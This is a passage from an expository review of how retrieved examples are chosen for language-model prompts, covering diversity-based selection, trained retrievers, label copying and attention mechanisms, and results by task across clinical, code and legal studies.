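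To obtain variety automatically, they borrowed a rule called *maximal marginal relevance* from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. Carbonell and Goldstein wanted search results that did not repeat one another. The rule picks one item at a time, and at each step takes the candidate c with the highest value of

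λ · sim(target, c) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity between c and any item already chosen)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary ranking by similarity. Lower values penalise repetition more.

Suppose the target is a complaint about cold showers that the guest reported late. Cases A and B are complaints about cold showers, and C is a late report of broken heating. Their similarities to the target are 0.92, 0.91 and 0.80. A and B are 0.98 alike, while A and C are 0.40 alike. A comes first, since nothing is in the prompt yet. With λ = 0.5, the scores for second place are

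B: 0.5 · 0.91 − 0.5 · 0.98 = −0.035

C: 0.5 · 0.80 − 0.5 · 0.40 = 0.20

so the program takes C, and the model sees a late report as well as a cold shower. B would come second only if λ were above about 0.84.

Ye and colleagues compared this method with choosing the nearest neighbours, using eight examples from a case base of 512. With code-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.2% on school mathematics (random examples scored 64.6%), from 75.9% to 78.1% on commonsense questions (random 74.7%) and from 75.6% to 77.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another (random 74.9%). Values of λ around 0.5 or 0.6 worked best. With text-davinci-002, the average gain over nearest neighbours was only 0.4 points. The gain in mathematics is also limited to models of that period, since selection methods have failed to beat zero-shot prompting in mathematics with stronger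 models.

A *determinantal point process* scores a whole set of cases at once. For two cases with similarities r₁ and r₂ to the target and similarity s to each other, the score is

r₁² · r₂² · (1 − s²)

For A and B above, the score is 0.92² · 0.91² · (1 − 0.98²), or about 0.028. For A and C it is about 0.455, so the process makes that pair roughly sixteen times as probable. For larger sets, the last factor becomes the determinant of the table of similarities between all the cases. This determinant is the square of the volume that the cases' embeddings span, which is close to zero when two embeddings point in almost the same direction. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so in practice a program builds the set one case at a time, always adding the case that raises the score most.

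Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, combined this with training. They started from Rubin and colleagues' retriever, but used the language model to score sets of 16 examples instead of single ones, and trained the retriever to rank better sets above worse ones. Over twelve tasks, GPT-Neo averaged 30.7% with random examples, 45.7% with the nearest examples by BERT embeddings, 53.4% with Rubin's retriever and 56.8% with the new one, a 3.4-point gain over a retriever that was already trained.

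Diversity seems to account for little of the gain. With ordinary BERT embeddings and no further training, the set score averaged 45.4%, slightly worse than plain ranking. On six of the tasks, Ye, Wu and colleagues kept their trained embeddings but took the k highest-ranked examples. This averaged 60.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full method and 56.7% for Rubin's retriever with the same plain ranking. Training on sets therefore accounted for 3.6 points of the 4.0-point gain over Rubin's retriever.

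### Covering the parts of an answer

Variety helps more when no single stored case resembles the whole target. A calendar assistant may have many stored requests like "Book a meeting with Jake" and many like "Who is Jake's supervisor?", but almost none like "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor". If a user makes that last request, ranking cases by similarity could fill the prompt with bookings and leave out the questions about supervisors.

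Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, choose examples that together contain all the parts of the formal command that the target seems to need. A smaller model first drafts this command, and the method breaks the draft into fragments. It works through the fragments from largest to smallest, retrieving the most similar case that contains each one and crossing off any other fragments that the case covers. It continues until the prompt has enough examples.

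The test used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, on requests that combined two kinds of task. The case base held many simple requests but only 32 such combinations. With 24 examples, accuracy was 2.0% for random selection, 50.3% for the most similar cases and 73.5% for the covering set. Four covering examples did about as well as 24 similar ones. Even a similarity ranking that had access to the correct command reached only 59.6%, so better similarity scores would not have matched the covering set. On ordinary requests, which had close matches in the case base, the covering set improved accuracy less, from 81.7% with similar cases to 86.0%.

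The method depends on the quality of the draft. When the case base contained no combined requests, the drafting model got none of the targets right. Choosing cases to cover its drafts then gave 0.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for choosing cases by similarity alone. A cruder version, which covers the words of the request and needs no draft, reached 35.3%.

How many examples a prompt needs therefore depends on how they were chosen. Ye, Wu and colleagues likewise report that four examples from their retriever mostly did better than 32 from Rubin's. The order of the examples again mattered less than which ones were chosen. Ye and colleagues shuffled the examples five times for each mathematics problem in one of their case bases. Scores averaged 65.4% with random cases, 68.6% with the nearest cases and 69.4% with cases chosen by maximal marginal relevance. They report a variation of around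 one point between orders.

### What a trained retriever learns

A retriever trained on the model's probabilities works, but the training doesn't explain why. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed Rubin's retriever in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* and found two things.

The trained retriever seems to mix several levels of similarity, in proportions that vary by task. BERT processes a text in twelve layers. The lower layers mostly capture wording, and the higher ones meaning. For writing shell commands, the trained retriever's embeddings looked more like those of the lower layers. This fits the scores on that task, where BM25, which matches words, beat BERT embeddings 58.8% to 52.5%.

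The retriever also tends to return cases whose *answers* resemble the target's, even though it isn't given the target's answer. In training, the cases that most raise the probability of a correct answer usually have a similar answer themselves, and the loss moves them closer to the problems they helped with. The retriever therefore learns to place a new target near stored cases that share its likely answer, which amounts to guessing the answer.

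If that is where the gain comes from, a retriever trained to predict answers directly, without a language model, should do well. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one this way on the stored labels. On five classification tasks, GPT-Neo averaged 46.7% with random examples, 47.9% with the nearest by ordinary BERT embeddings, 55.7% with Rubin's retriever and 61.1% with theirs. On five tasks with longer outputs, such as whole programs, which are much harder to guess than one of a few labels, their retriever averaged 48.8% and Rubin's 53.4%.

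In classification, part of the improvement credited to good examples may come from the retriever acting as a small classifier, whose predictions reach the language model through the labels of the cases it selects. Sentiment tests by Liu and colleagues in 2021 show how large that part can be. With ordinary RoBERTa embeddings, a majority vote of the retrieved labels was right 50.2% of the time, about chance, while GPT-3 reached 92.0% using the same cases. After RoBERTa was trained on sentiment labels, the vote alone was right 92.5% of the time, and GPT-3 added less than a point. Any study of a trained retriever could separate the two contributions by reporting this vote, which takes almost no extra work.

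If a company trained a retriever this way on past refund decisions, it would tend to show the model past approvals whenever a new request looked likely to be approved. The prompt would seem to contain several independent precedents, even though the retriever had chosen them all based on one early guess.

Guessing answers is also specific to a task, which helps explain why these retrievers work poorly on other tasks. Ye, Wu and colleagues found that a retriever trained for judging whether one sentence follows from another was of little use for anything else. Liu, Wang and colleagues offer an untrained alternative that reweights BERT's layers for each target. It improves on the best simple ranking by an average of 1.4 points for classification and 2.1 for the longer outputs. Those gains are much smaller than those from training, but the method needs no labelled data.

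### Topic coverage

A more recent method returns to the idea of covering parts, but for ordinary questions instead of formal commands. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, have GPT-4o label each stored case with its main topics. A small network then learns to predict topics from an embedding, so that it can also estimate which topics a new target needs. Separately, they run the answering model on the stored cases without examples and record how often it is right on each topic. A case's score is

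Σ over topics t of need(t) · cover(t) / known(t)

where need(t) is how strongly the target involves the topic, cover(t) is how much the case would add on it, and known(t) is the model's accuracy on it. They also add a term for ordinary similarity. After each choice, the program recomputes cover(t) so that topics already in the prompt count for less.

One target question is what organisms that mainly eat plants are called. The network's estimates of need are 0.91 for "carnivore", 0.90 for "omnivore" and 0.87 for "herbivore", and the model's accuracy on these topics is 0.72, 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing need by accuracy gives about 1.26, 1.06 and 1.16. "Herbivore" moves ahead of "omnivore" because the model is less accurate on it. The program therefore picks one question each about carnivores, herbivores and omnivores, in that order. The herbivore question is what herbivores eat, and its recorded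 answer is "plants", so this example nearly reveals the target's answer.

Unlike most of the earlier studies, this one includes both zero-shot and random-example baselines. The table shows accuracy for the largest Llama model tested (8 billion parameters) with eight examples in the prompt.

| Test | No examples | Random | Nearest | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.7 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
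| SciQ (school science) | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 53.7 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 44.1 | 46.4 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 58.3 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Law | 87.4 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Choosing examples to cover the topics scores 13.5 points higher on average than using no examples. Random examples account for 4.6 of those points, choosing the nearest cases adds 6.6, and covering topics adds the last 2.4. The split varies greatly between tests. In law, most of the gain comes from having any examples, while on the medical questions almost all of it comes from choosing them well.

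Nearest-neighbour ranking is not the strongest competitor, however. Kweon and colleagues report that, across all the open models, topic coverage has an average relative improvement of 1.59% over the two best rival methods. For the 8-billion-parameter model the gain is less than one percentage point, and on MNLI one rival is marginally ahead. That rival runs the language model on each of 30 candidates for every target, which on QNLI takes 37 times as long. The comparison leaves out trained retrievers and includes the determinantal method only in its untrained form, so it does not show whether topic coverage would beat a retriever trained for the task.

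The models were also modest by current standards. The open ones had at most 8 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were small versions from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern, scoring 61.7% on the medical questions with no examples, 64.2% with five random ones, 70.3% with the five nearest and 72.4% with five chosen for topic coverage.

Choosing examples by similarity has its weakest record on CommonsenseQA. When Ye, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, it scored 42.5% with random examples, 35.4% with the nearest ones and 37.2% with those chosen by their own trained retriever. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 79% with random examples and 76% with similar ones, but they used only 100 questions and the random condition took a vote over three sets of examples, so that difference may mean nothing. In one of the errors they describe, the target question asked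 which place in a home would be hardest to dust, and the options included "most buildings". The last retrieved example asked where dust accumulates and gave "most buildings" as the answer, and GPT-3.5 chose the same words for the target question. With unrelated examples, it correctly chose the attic.

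## What a model takes from an example

A prompt might contain a past complaint about a cold shower, followed by "Decision: approved", and then a new complaint about a cold shower. The past case could help a language model in four ways. It shows the format of an answer, which is one word after "Decision:". It shows that "approved" is one of the possible answers. It is evidence of how problems map to answers, here which complaints earn a refund. It also contains a finished answer that the model can copy.

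The format and the possible answers should explain most of the gain from random examples (R − Z), while the mapping and the copied answer should matter more for the extra gain from similar ones (S − R). A wrong outcome recorded in the case base does little harm if the model takes only the format from that example, but a lot if the model copies the outcome.

### Format and possible answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models use the mapping from inputs to labels. They gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, sixteen randomly chosen examples with random labels. Scores were only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most comparisons, examples with random labels still did clearly better than no examples.

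Changing the other parts of the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the problem texts with text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Prompts that listed only problems or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

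*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how examples affect three kinds of error. Without examples, a model may give an answer outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" when the choices are positive and negative, give an allowed answer in words that the grading program does not recognise, or choose the wrong label. On nine classification datasets, five random examples reliably fixed the first two kinds of error in four models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They had little net effect on the third, because they made many right answers wrong while correcting others. An instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as the examples.

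Random examples may add nothing for a model that already answers in the expected form. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B classify political texts, and random examples lowered the score in all twelve comparisons.

The set of answers in the examples can also mislead a model. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. At most 12% of the answers favoured "dog", compared with 51–86% when the examples included both labels. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but 0% with eight "cat" labels. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

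These were toy tasks with one-word answers, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. The problem is still relevant to retrieval because the nearest cases often share an outcome. If all eight complaints in a prompt ended in refusal, the examples don't show that approval is possible. Long and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when every retrieved example had the same label as the correct answer. The examples were then less effective at keeping answers within the allowed set and format.

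### The mapping from problem to answer

Random labels are a mild test of whether the mapping from inputs to labels matters, since with two possible answers about half the labels are right by chance. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage-point drop in correct labels, so going from all correct to half correct would lower it by about 15 points.

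The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. It was close to zero mainly on tasks that the models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, could hardly do even with correct examples. An average over many datasets includes these tasks, so it makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the models can do.

Flipping every label is a harsher test. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models film reviews with praise labelled "negative" and criticism labelled "positive", and made similar changes to other tasks. They graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. The average for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell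 as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions never did worse than guessing.

Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and smaller models have since become easier to sway. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 47.4% of film reviews correctly with eight flipped examples and 92.5% with correct ones. It followed the flipped labels about half the time, so the examples changed its answers but it did not fully adopt their mapping. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of a label, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. The accuracies are better evidence, because that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when the two differ.

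Wrong labels also matter in current commercial models when the examples are similar to the target. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) found that the performance of six such models fell by an average of 12.6 points when 30% of the stored cases had plausible wrong labels.

### Copying the nearest answer

Min and colleagues chose their sixteen examples at random, so few of them closely resembled the target. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison using the target's nearest neighbours as examples. On three sets of product and business reviews, GPT-J did about equally well with correct and random labels when the examples were random, but much worse with random labels when the examples were nearest neighbours.

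They attribute this to the *copying effect*, the model's tendency to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the target. For the target "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price," the prompt contained a similar review, "This player is not worth any price." GPT-J answered "terrible" when that review was labeled "terrible" and "great" when it was wrongly labeled "great".

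Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by putting an exact copy of the target among the examples. The table shows how often the models repeated the copy's label.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The top row is weak evidence of copying, since a model that ignored the copy would often give the correct label anyway. The bottom row is much stronger evidence. With ordinary random examples, GPT-J labeled 84.4% of the same reviews correctly, so without copying it should have agreed with a wrong label only about 16% of the time.

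Lyu and colleagues took unlabelled sentences similar to the target and gave them random labels. With these as examples, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets, compared with 61.0% with no examples. They then made two changes to discourage the model from copying the labels. They replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in its source, which was usually on the same subject but less similar to the target. They also used synonyms as labels, such as "good" and "bad" when the answer had to be "great" or "terrible". The average rose to 65.8%. The labels were still random, so the examples must have helped in some way other than by showing the correct label for each input.

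Newer models vary in how much they copy. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which copying and following a rule lead to different answers. The prompt says that invented words take the ending *-il* for "small", *-or* for "big", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many". It then gives examples, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". Following the rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

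Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. Training seems to matter more. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, the closest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion. Fine-tuning can also encourage copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models fine-tuned only on prompts with similar examples copied labels blindly more often than models whose training prompts included dissimilar ones.

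### Repeated patterns and weighted votes

There are two simple accounts of how a model could get an answer from its examples. Both involve components called *attention heads*. At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier positions and gathers information from each in proportion to its weight.

According to the first account, some attention heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, these *induction heads* make B more likely to come next. Suppose a prompt contains the fault code "E47" followed by "denied", and ends with "E47". A head in an earlier layer records, at the position of "denied", that the previous token was "E47". At the final "E47", a head in a later layer finds that record and raises the probability of "denied". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the same mechanism underlies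 learning from examples more generally.

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. The first evidence that they help models learn from examples came from models with only one to three layers, as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) points out. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that blocking this pattern of attention made larger models, such as Llama-3-8B, worse at picking up patterns from examples. But exact repetition cannot explain how a model matches two complaints that share no words.

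The second account treats the examples as voters. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that a model compares the target with each example and adds up the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to closer examples. Attention heads compute their weights with a formula of this form:

weight of example i = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T))

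Here sᵢ is the similarity of example i to the target, and the temperature T sets how evenly the weight is spread across the examples. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar examples.

Suppose a prompt contains three past refund requests with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and T is 0.1. Dividing each similarity by T and exponentiating gives e⁹ ≈ 8,103 for the first request and e⁶ ≈ 403 for each of the others, so the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If the first request was refused and the other two were approved, refusal wins with 91% of the vote. Outvoting it would take 21 approvals at similarity 0.6, since e⁹/e⁶ is about 20.1. At T = 1, the weights would be about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the two approvals would win.

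This would explain the copying effect, and also why labels matter more when examples are similar to the target. Han and colleagues looked for such a vote in GPT-J while it classified film reviews. They averaged the labels in the prompt, using the attention weights of individual heads. For some heads in the upper half of the model, the result matched GPT-J's answer up to 89.2% of the time.

The voting account is incomplete, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The order of examples affects a real model's answers but would not change the result of a vote. A vote over randomly labelled examples should also give random answers, but models often do well with such examples, presumably because they also use what they learned in training.

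*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a more detailed study, combines the two accounts. It traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose stored class matches the target's class and copy them. These work like induction heads that match a class instead of a word. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label, and without them the model is biased towards whichever label came last.

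In this circuit, an example gets no extra weight for being worded like the target. In one set of prompts, replacing an example sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, reduced the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. This seems to conflict with a vote in which a near-duplicate example decides the answer. But Gao and Gao used clear-cut classes and did not select examples for their similarity to the target. Similar wording may matter more when the model can't classify the target, as with a refund request that depends on one detail.

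In another test of the voting account, Mishra and colleagues compared the language model with a plain majority vote of the retrieved labels. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false assignments to a category. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B scored 0.548 without examples and 0.774 with the twenty nearest examples. The plain vote recovered 93% of that gain. On sentences from party manifestos, it recovered 75% of the corresponding gain. The language model improved on the vote most when the leading labels had similar support, and not at all when the retrieved examples all had the same label.

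Swapping the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the retrieved examples lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on the violence reports from 0.806 to 0.430, although the prompt still contained the correct definitions. So for tasks like these, similar examples mainly supply their labels. A vote among the examples' labels can explain less of a model's performance when answers rarely repeat, as with factual questions, where GPT-3 did much better than it would have by copying the answer from the most similar example.

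### A control for length

Examples also make a prompt longer, which could affect a model regardless of their content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this by replacing the examples with random text of the same length.

The study tested twelve open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks in Ukrainian: sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and predicting which of seven outcomes a court reached in 196 cases. Two models gave no usable answers. For the other ten, examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news but only 3.4 points on legal outcomes. Eight of the ten gained less on the legal task than on news.

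Ovcharov then measured how much the examples changed each model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that it computes just before it answers. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without examples:

change from content = change with examples − change with random text

The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points. All measurements of internal change come from the news task.

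| Model | News, no examples | Gain on news | Gain on legal outcomes | Change with examples | Change with random text | Change from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 33.3% | +23.5 | +3.1 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | +47.5 | +5.1 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% | +29.4 | +9.7 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | +37.3 | +9.7 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
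| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4% | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | +35.0 | −0.5 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | +14.7 | +1.5 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% | +2.5 | +4.6 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 |

On news, models whose hidden states changed more in response to the content of the examples tended to benefit more from them (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). On legal outcomes the correlation was 0.59 (p = 0.074). The total change in the hidden state did not predict the gain on news (correlation 0.20). These results do not show larger changes leading to worse results, as one might expect if examples did harm by pushing the hidden state away from where it should be.

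Random text alone accounted for 79% of the total change in Llama 3.3 70B but only 11% in Qwen3 32B. It accounted for less than 40% in nine of the twelve models, although the abstract gives a range of 40–79%. Length is therefore a minor confound for most models but a serious one for some.

Ten models are few for a correlation, and without Granite it drops to 0.50, which is not significant for nine models. A simpler predictor in the table is accuracy without examples, which has a rank correlation of about −0.75 with the gain on news. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a low starting score leaves more room to improve. But it also fits the evidence that examples often help by showing the format and the possible answers. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable rather than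 mistaken.

The gain on legal outcomes may be small because Ovcharov cut each legal example to 300 characters, from a typical length of 5,000 to 30,000, to fit the smaller models. An excerpt that short may leave out the facts that decided the case but still show the format and one possible outcome.

Ovcharov also tested cause and effect in Llama 3.3 70B by blocking all attention from the final position of the prompt to the examples. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the examples' content was harming this model. But the rise amounts to about seven of the 204 texts, and the original loss of 2.5 points, or five texts, was not statistically significant. The experiment used a compressed 4-bit version of the model, which may behave differently from the original. The block also covered only the last position. The model could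 still use the examples when processing the target text, which comes after them, so some of their content may have reached the answer anyway.

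## Tasks in which retrieved examples raise accuracy

Examples helped Ovcharov's models about seven times as much in sorting news as in predicting court outcomes. With differences this large, an average over many tasks doesn't reliably predict the gain on any one of them. A common explanation is that examples help most when they contain information the model lacks. For example, a language model's training data includes thousands of film reviews but probably not the labels one hospital invented for its own records. Many of the gains outside mathematics fit this explanation, although a recent test with puzzles suggests that the missing information need not be a fact.

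### Labels that an institution defines for itself

A program extracts information from a doctor's note more accurately when it can identify the note's sections, such as the patient's history and current medication. Healthcare institutions divide their notes differently, as Kurt Miller of the Mayo Clinic points out in the summary of a 2025 webinar held by AMIA, a medical informatics association. A model may therefore recognise a list of drugs but still assign it to the wrong local heading.

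Miller, Bedrick and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic few-shot prompting for clinical note section classification*, tested seven small open models on two collections of notes, with two different sets of section labels. Their retriever searched labeled sections and put the most similar ones in the prompt. All seven models had their best F1 scores with these examples, on every task and both collections. On the main task, similar examples raised macro F1 by an average of 39.3% over no examples and 21.1% over a fixed set of randomly chosen examples. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, so a rare section type counts as much as a common one.

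These percentages could be percentage points or relative increases. Either way, more than half of the gain over zero-shot prompting came from choosing similar examples, and the rest came from adding even random examples. This is unusually good evidence for retrieval because the study includes both baselines and the result held for every model.

Simple arithmetic suggests why choosing matters so much when there are many labels. Suppose a scheme has 100 equally common labels and the prompt contains ten random examples. The probability that at least one of them has the target's label is

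1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

so nine times out of ten the model never sees the right label in use. If similar texts tend to have the same label, the ten nearest cases will probably include it. With only four equally common labels, ten random examples include the right one 94% of the time, which leaves a retriever much less to add.

The models in the clinical-note study were small, and stronger ones may leave less room for improvement. *Decoding Complications* tests recent models on free-text entries from stroke registries, using a scheme with 89 labels. With the first version of the prompt, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 88.9%, and Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, had 87.2%. MedGemma 27B, which Google built for medical use, scored 64.4%. A second version of the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score to 92.4%. The model found 92.9% of the correct labels, up from 83.3%, although a larger share of the labels it assigned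 were wrong. Anyone who compares retrieved examples with a first-draft prompt may therefore credit the examples with a gain that a better prompt would also have brought.

### Kinds of flaw in program code

In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Trad and Chehab (2025) had the model name the types of flaw in a function, such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory). There were only four labels, and a function could have more than one. Despite the paper's title, the model did not have to detect whether the code was vulnerable, because the prompt stated that it was.

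The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Its F1 score was 36.4% with no examples, 65.7% with ten random ones and 71.4% with the ten most similar. About five sixths of the gain came from having examples of any kind. The examples probably didn't help by showing the answer format, since the zero-shot prompt already listed the four codes and told the model to reply with nothing else. Random examples may instead have shown Gemini how often each code occurs and which codes tend to go together in this collection. That would also be local information, but almost any sample of the cases would supply it.

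Similarity mattered more on a stricter measure, the share of functions for which Gemini named exactly the right set of flaws. Gemini scored 17.4% with no examples, 38.9% with ten random ones and 48.6% with ten similar ones. Trad and Chehab also tried copying the labels of the single most similar function without using Gemini. This was exactly right 41.8% of the time, better than Gemini with random examples and less than seven points below Gemini with similar ones.

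When they copied from more than one case, they assigned every label that any of the cases had. With ten cases this was exactly right only 4.6% of the time, because a single extra label makes the answer wrong. A majority vote would have been a fairer comparison. It recovered most of the gain in Mishra and colleagues' tests on political texts and might have done well here.

Stored cases can also serve as training data. Trad and Chehab fine-tuned Gemini (adjusted its weights by further training) on 2,000 functions for $36.61, and it reached an F1 score of 59.3%. Gemini without fine-tuning scored higher with two retrieved examples. But CodeBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on program code, reached 91.2% after 40 minutes of training on one graphics processor, compared with 74.1% for the best retrieval result, which used 20 examples.

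Trad and Chehab recommend retrieval as a practical compromise for people without the equipment or expertise to train a model. With four fixed labels and thousands of labelled functions, a 17-point deficit is a lot to accept for that convenience. Retrieval is more attractive when labels change often, because a new case is available as soon as someone stores it, whereas a classifier needs retraining.

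### Private functions and house style

Language models can write Python well, but they have not been trained on a company's private functions. *A Case-based Reasoning Approach to Dynamic Few-Shot Prompting for Code Generation* (Dannenhauer, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on requests like those that customers send to GoCharlie, a marketing-content platform. GPT-4 had to write Python programs using seven private functions, for example to search the web, generate an image or save a result. Each of the 41 stored cases contained a request, a plan in plain words and working code.

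GPT-4 failed on nine of 30 requests when the prompt only described the functions. It failed on seven when every prompt included the same three randomly picked cases, and on six when each prompt included the three cases most similar to the request. Retrieval therefore beat fixed examples by one request, which is far too small a difference to support a general claim.

GPT-4 called the functions in the wrong order on four requests without examples and on none with them. But failures caused by a wrong guess about what a function would return rose from one to six with the fixed examples, and to four with the similar ones. For instance, a program might extract the title of a generated blog post by cutting the text at the first full stop, even though the title may not end with one. A working program shows the order of the calls, which may be hard to convey in a description, but it may also lead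 the model to expect every output to look like the one in the example.

An organisation's preferred way of writing is just as hard to guess. In another 2024 study, *Retrieval Augmented Generation with LLMs for Explaining Business Process Models*, Minor and Kaucher had GPT-4 explain business process diagrams to people who cannot read them. Their collection had 37 cases, each pairing a diagram of a real process, such as an insurance claim, with a human expert's step-by-step description and explanation of the symbols. GPT-4 wrote a first explanation with the most similar case in its prompt, then revised it with the next most similar, and so on.

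Minor and Kaucher report that GPT-4 explained diagrams better when given retrieved examples of an expert's explanations than with zero-shot prompts. This is weak evidence that the similarity of the examples helped, because any of the expert's explanations would have shown GPT-4 that it should explain the symbols as well as the process. A comparison with randomly chosen diagrams could have settled whether similarity mattered.

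### Legal questions

CBR-RAG, the 2024 system by Wiratunga and colleagues, applied case-based retrieval to questions about Australian law. Each stored case contains a question, its answer and the legal passage that supports the answer. The system can compare a new question with the stored questions, the supporting passages, or both. Wiratunga and colleagues tried each comparison with general-purpose embeddings and with embeddings from a model trained on legal text. They found that the retrieved cases significantly improved the answers.

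It is less clear what the cases contributed, because each one includes a passage of law as well as a solved problem. If two questions concern the same section of an act, the passage may supply the rule directly, and the stored answer may add nothing. Testing this would require comparing a version that has only the passages with one that has only the questions and answers. Automatic scores can also mislead, because they measure how close a free-text answer is to a reference answer. A reply that leaves out one "not" can score well but give the client the wrong advice.

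Similarity also contributed less than one might expect in the legal test by Kweon and colleagues, where most of the gain came from having any examples at all.

### Puzzles that need no outside facts

If examples help only by supplying missing facts, they should be useless when the prompt already contains every fact the task requires. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this, although the study had a different purpose.

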